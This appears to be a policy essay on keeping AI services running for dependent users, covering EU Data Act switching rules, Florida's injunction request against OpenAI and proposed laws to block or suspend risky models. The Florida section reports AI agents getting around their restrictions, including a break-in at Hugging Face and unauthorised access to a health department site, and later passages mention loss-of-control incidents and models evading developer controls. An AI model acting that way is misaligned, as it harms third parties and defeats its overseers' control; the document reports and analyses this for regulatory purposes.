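Consider a bank that uses a model to summarise loan applications and flag missing documents for its staff. It wants to move to another company's model and gives notice on day 0. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), by Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, lists the steps a bank must complete before it can even test a model on internal data: supplier and cyber onboarding, a security assessment, due diligence on the provider, data-handling agreements and access controls. The paper does not give durations, so those below are invented.

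| Step | Days needed | Finished by | Period under the Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the new supplier and sign a contract | 60 | Day 60 | Notice, up to two months |
| Export the data and load it | 5 | Day 65 | Transition |
| Adapt prompts and tool connections | 15 | Day 80 | Transition |
| Test on 2,000 past applications | 20 | Day 100 | The 30-day transition ends on day 90 |
| Run both models side by side on live work | 30 | Day 130 | Extension needed |
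| Train staff and get approval | 20 | Day 150 | Extension needed |

Moving the data takes five of the 150 days, so the bank would still need 145 if the export were instant. Testing and approval take 70 days, and checking the supplier takes another 60. The bank's most valuable right is therefore the right to extend the transition, which it should use to keep the old service for 60 days beyond the normal period. A hospital replacing a diagnostic model would probably need longer, because it would also have to validate the new model on patients' records or scans.

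The bank can do most of this work before it needs to switch. If it has approved a second supplier and adapted its prompts, the remaining steps take 75 days. If it has also tested the second model, trained staff and obtained approval, it only has to load recent data, which takes five days or less.

### A second supplier or an open-weight model

The bank first has to decide which second model to prepare, and Hudson's method could help it shortlist candidates. The method sorts 452 public tests into 41 kinds of work and combines them into scores for 38 areas of banking. For each test, it compares every pair of models that have taken it and credits the higher scorer with a win. Wins count for more on tests that are widely used, recent and still able to separate the best models. The data cover 288 models from 25 organisations, including open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for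 others to download.

A high score makes a model worth testing but doesn't show that it can replace the one in use. Hudson notes that a model that leads a well-known general test may do worse at document-based compliance work, and that a bank still needs its own internal evaluation after screening. In Casey and colleagues' call-centre project, most of the models that passed the initial checks failed the later tests.

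One way to keep a second model ready is to use it on a small amount of real work. If the bank handles 1,000 loan applications a week and sends 50 to both models, it will have 2,600 comparisons after a year, more than the test in the example required. Staff also learn how the second model fails. Without such tests, a connection to a second provider is of little use, which may be why routing software did not speed up the projects Kim studied.

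An open-weight model can be a stronger fallback because the bank can keep the model when it changes supplier. If the bank runs the model on rented servers and the licence lets it do so with any provider, the weights, including any fine-tuned version, are probably a digital asset that the bank can take with it. The server provider sells infrastructure, so it must also help the bank reach functional equivalence on the new service. The bank must still check the new host's security and confirm that the model gives matching answers there, since a host may compress the weights or change settings to save money. But most of the evidence from the bank's earlier tests remains relevant.

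The bank would have to run and safeguard the open-weight model itself. If the model is less accurate, staff may also have to handle the difficult applications. That may be acceptable for a short period. A second commercial supplier is easier to manage and will often perform better, but a US export-control order could cut off both suppliers if they are American. A copy of an open-weight model already running in Europe would be much harder to cut off.

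### Objections and the proposed amendments

Providers have to rewrite contracts, build export tools and, from January 2027, absorb the cost of transfers. They will probably recover some of these costs from all their customers, including those who never switch. The burden is heaviest for small software companies, which have fewer customers to spread the costs across.

Export tools also create a security risk, because a thief with an administrator's password could use one to copy everything a customer has stored. The Act requires a high level of security throughout the switch. A provider could reduce the risk further by asking a second employee of the customer to approve any bulk export, as long as it did not use this step to delay customers who want to leave.

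The right to leave may also discourage providers from tailoring a service to one customer. If a company spends €300,000 adapting a product for a hospital and earns €20,000 a month from it, it needs 15 months to recover its money. If the hospital leaves after six months, the company loses €180,000. The Act allows for this by permitting fixed-term contracts with proportionate penalties for ending them early. It also exempts mostly custom-built services from the ban on switching charges, the duty of functional equivalence and the technical standards. The rules on notice, transition, continuity and export still apply to these services.

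That exemption weakens the Act for customers who may need it most, because a highly customised service is usually the hardest to replace. It does not cover services that a provider sells widely through its catalogue, so an AI developer could not claim it just because customers fine-tune a standard model.

The Commission proposed further relief in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal includes exemptions from the switching rules for smaller providers and custom-made services, according to the European Commission's *Digital package*. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that the Council presidency, which leads negotiations among the member states, proposed a revised text on 22 June 2026. The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that week that added provisions on oversight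 of the Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that the Council's compromise would expressly allow early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. It would also exempt smaller providers' contracts signed before 12 September 2025 from some of the rules. The text was still open to negotiation. This exemption would do little for OpenAI or Google, but it could cover a company that sells hospitals diagnostic software built on their models. The hospital would then have weaker rights against that company, even if the company had full rights against the model's developer.

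National authorities enforce the Act and member states set the penalties, so a customer's protection may vary by country. The Dutch authorities gained their enforcement powers on 21 November 2025, according to Houthoff's *ACM and AP now authorised to enforce Data Act* (2025). The Dutch regulator ACM supervises cloud providers headquartered in the Netherlands, so a Dutch hospital with a foreign provider may depend on another country's regulator. ACM's draft guidance of October 2026 includes a 28-question checklist for contracts and confirms that old contracts must comply too.

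ACM also studied Dutch energy suppliers and found that few had changed cloud provider, because they feared high costs and disruption. Those that had switched were satisfied with the result, according to Analist.nl's *ACM*. This may mean that the fears are exaggerated, or that only the companies that could switch most easily did so.

### When the provider chooses to leave

The Act's introductory text describes switching as a "customer-driven operation", and the rules are written for cases where the old provider would prefer to keep the customer. A provider can demand at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, but Articles 23 to 31 set no minimum notice for a provider that ends its own service.

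A customer could try to use the rules anyway. On the day an AI company announced that it was leaving the EU, a bank could submit a switching request and extend the transition by several months. Under the Act, the contract "remains applicable" during the transition and the provider must continue the service. The bank would argue that the company therefore has to stay until the move is complete. The company would answer that the contract's termination clause also remains applicable, and that if the clause allows it to leave after 30 days, a switching request cannot change that. The Act does not clearly settle the dispute, and the bank's argument would not help if the company cut off access before the bank could make a request.

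Lawmakers could close this gap by treating a provider's announcement of withdrawal as a switching request from every customer. The provider would then have to continue the service through the notice and transition periods, and dependent users could ask for longer. In the bank's case, the normal 90 days would still be too short, so the law would need to guarantee such users either at least 150 days or a right to an extension. It would also need exceptions for insolvency, foreign orders and services that a regulator has found too dangerous to continue.

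Until then, a fixed-term contract can protect a customer by binding the provider for the length of the term, but it may also penalise the customer for leaving early. A hospital should therefore ask for a contract that binds the provider for, say, two years but lets the hospital leave with two months' notice, and should expect to pay more for it.

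## Orders that stop new models but leave existing services running

A regulator can pressure an AI company by stopping its next model, without taking anything away from people who use its current ones. Florida has asked a court for such an order against OpenAI, though some of the state's other demands would change ChatGPT for existing users.

### Florida's request

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and released it without proper safeguards. The suit seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

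On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply during the lawsuit. The table lists the demands described in Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) and their likely effect on users.

| Florida's demand | Likely effect on current users |
|---|---|
| Develop no new models without independent safety guardrails | None at first |
| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Teenagers lose it, even for schoolwork |
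| Limit human-like features, such as first-person language, and stop prolonging conversations | The chatbot changes for everyone, which may distress those attached to it |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent | Some young children lose access |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy | None |

The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, including a break-in at Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models) and unauthorised access to an Australian health department's site. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Most of those investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm.

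OpenAI replied that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The motion used such statements against OpenAI and Altman, arguing that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The injunction would still matter, because OpenAI could no longer decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling by early December 2026.

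Florida's demand that OpenAI halt development is the one most likely to make the company stop serving the state instead of adapting ChatGPT. OpenAI would lose some business in Florida by keeping minors off ChatGPT, but a halt to development would hold back its products everywhere. Only about one American in fifteen lives in Florida, so OpenAI could lose less by leaving the state than by halting development.

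Leaving Florida might not free OpenAI from the order, because the lawsuit concerns what it has already done there. But the judge would have less reason to keep the order in force once nobody in the state used ChatGPT. OpenAI could also argue that a Florida court should not control research done in California. As Scribner notes, companies can challenge state restrictions in court, and federal law may override some of them.

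The court can grant some demands and refuse others. It could also adjust the demand about minors, since OpenAI launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August. If an outside expert found that version safe, teenagers could keep it while losing access to the adult product.

### Proposals to let governments block a model

California is considering whether to give its courts clearer power to block risky AI models. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom set up a working group to recommend stronger AI safety laws within two months. Anthropic sent its suggestions on 15 October in a letter described in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. A judge could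 then forbid the developer to release the model, use it internally or keep developing it.

Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred narrower steps, such as switching off one agent or cutting off one customer. OpenAI's recommendations, sent five days later, supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but not court orders to block risky models.

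Anthropic has an interest in requiring a court hearing, because it would make an order like the June directive harder to repeat. A hearing could also help users that depend on the service, such as hospitals and banks, if the law let them tell the judge what they would lose.

Anthropic has also offered Congress a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), federal officials could stop a developer from releasing or using a model under this draft, but only where there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If Anthropic described the June evidence accurately, the government could not have used this power against Fable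 5. The power also would not cover most of Florida's complaints about children.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger bills that members of Congress have proposed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Block release or use above the damage threshold |
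| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval a model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set standards, block releases, issue emergency halts and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would lack most of the new testing that would help show when to do so. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as "targeted" and limited to a serious and immediate danger.

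None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also override state laws. A company cannot escape a federal rule by leaving one state, but it could still threaten to leave a state that has stricter rules.

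The European Commission already has a similar power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a provider fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

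The Act uses "withdraw" to mean keeping an AI system from being supplied further, rather than a provider's decision to leave. It uses "recall" to mean taking back or disabling what customers already have. If the same definitions apply to models, the Commission could close a model to new customers and let existing customers keep using it. The distinction is harder to apply to a model that customers reach over the internet, because the provider supplies it again with every answer.

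Article 93 contains no provision on continuity for existing users. It sets no notice period and does not require the Commission to check whether a replacement is ready. The Commission may act only where "necessary and appropriate", so it could consider continuity, but a hospital could not rely on it to do so.

### Six remedies in order of harm to users

| Remedy | What existing users lose at first | What the company stands to lose |
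|---|---|---|
| Fine | Nothing | Money |
| Outside monitors | Nothing | Control over what others learn of its faults |
| Bar on new releases | Nothing, though their model slowly falls behind | Customers who move to rivals |
| Limit on one feature or group | That feature, or that group's access | Income from the feature or group |
| Return to an earlier model | Some abilities, and work built around the newer model | Its best product |
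| Full suspension | The whole service | All its income in the jurisdiction |

A fine fails when paying it costs less than obeying the rule. New York's law on frontier models, in force from January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, or less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same developer $600 million.

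Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation could produce a trivial fine or an enormous one, depending on what the court counts as a violation. Counting ten misleading advertisements would limit the fine to $100,000, while counting 50,000 affected children would allow up to $500 million. A fine that large could eventually affect users if it left a financially weak company unable to pay its computing bills.

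Monitors are useful when a regulator doesn't know enough to write a sensible order. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that, in earlier state bills, New York and California dropped mandatory outside evaluation before passage, while Illinois kept it.

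A monitor who depends on the company for income may hesitate to report bad news. Anthropic's letter to Newsom proposes that developers pay into a state-run fund. This is better than its federal draft, which lets developers pay evaluators directly if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Monitors also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to pass tests before release is effective only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

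A bar on new releases works slowly. The provider in the earlier invented example earns $100 million a year in a country and would have to spend $30 million to comply with a rule. If the bar made it lose another 5% of its original customers each month, it would take a year to lose $30 million in profit. A full suspension would cost it that much in about 110 days, but would cause users $5 million of harm a day, or almost $550 million over that period.

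A bar on new models puts slow pressure on a developer only if its rivals can still release them. If the bar covered the whole industry, as OpenAI's comment about "one company" might imply, no developer would lose customers to a newer product, so each would have less reason to comply quickly. An industry-wide bar may still be right when every developer's next model poses the same danger. A bar on one company, however, may lead its customers to move to a rival with worse safeguards.

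The order must also define "new model". Otherwise a company could add major abilities to an existing model and call it an update. A workable definition would cover any change that significantly improved the model's results on agreed tests of dangerous abilities. It should exempt security repairs, because blocking them would leave users with known faults.

Limits on a feature or group of users work best when the danger has clear boundaries. Scribner gives the example of Illinois, which bars AI from providing mental-health treatment independently but allows limited administrative and supplementary uses. A limit on a group fails if the company cannot identify the people it covers, as Anthropic found when it had to exclude foreign nationals. Limiting one feature also does little to restrict a general ability, such as finding software flaws, that users can reach through many features. Some users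 may also depend on the restricted feature.

Customers can return to an earlier model only if the provider can still run one that doesn't share the fault. Older Claude models remained available in June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. A year after the release, customers might have rewritten their software and instructions around the newer model, so going back would take much longer. The older model can also be more dangerous, as critics of GPT-4o would argue. A regulator could require providers to keep a tested earlier version available for six months after each major release.

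Full suspension puts the most pressure on a company, but the company may doubt that a regulator would suspend a service hospitals need. A Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. CSIS found that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had dropped the idea, but in July 2026 two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would revive it. The act would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The ability to throttle could be the most useful of these, because a provider could then cut most traffic while continuing to serve hospitals.

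### When the dangerous model is already running

A ban on releases does not restrict models that people already use, or models that only the developer's own staff and agents use. This is a serious objection to Florida's approach, because several of the incidents it cites involved agents working for OpenAI, not products sold to customers. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups asked for independent tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it sells one.

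A ban on release could prolong the internal danger if the company kept using the model for research while it waited for permission to sell it. Florida's demand goes further by covering development. But training a new model and using a finished one are different activities, so the order should name both. Anthropic's proposal does this by letting a court stop a model's internal use, and the SAFE AI Act would require government tests before that use begins.

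Regulators could make more use of orders that stop a company from using an unreleased model internally. No hospital or bank depends directly on such a model, so the order can be strict without interrupting their work. The company loses research time, which gives it a strong reason to fix the problem. If the company also uses the model to detect attacks on its public service, the order could indirectly weaken that service, so a court might allow that one use under supervision.

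An order to halt internal use of unreleased models is hard to enforce from outside, because a company can run such a model without any customer noticing. A monitor inside the company could check which models its computers were running and who had access to them. The order and the monitor therefore work better together than either would alone.

If the danger comes from a model the public already uses, the regulator has to compare the cost of stopping it with the cost of waiting. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each day of causing a $10 billion disaster. That is an average cost of $10 million a day, twice the $5 million a day users would lose in the earlier example. The regulator should suspend the model immediately, provided that suspension would remove the danger. It might not if attackers could still use the model from another country.

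If the daily chance is 0.02%, the average cost falls to $2 million a day. Over the 120 days that users need to switch, waiting would cost $240 million, while suspending the service immediately would cause $600 million of harm. The regulator should then set a firm end date and make users prepare for it. But if an older, safer model could handle most of users' tasks and cut their losses to $500,000 a day, the provider should move them to it at once. Keeping an older model ready lets a regulator act quickly against dangers that would not justify an immediate suspension.
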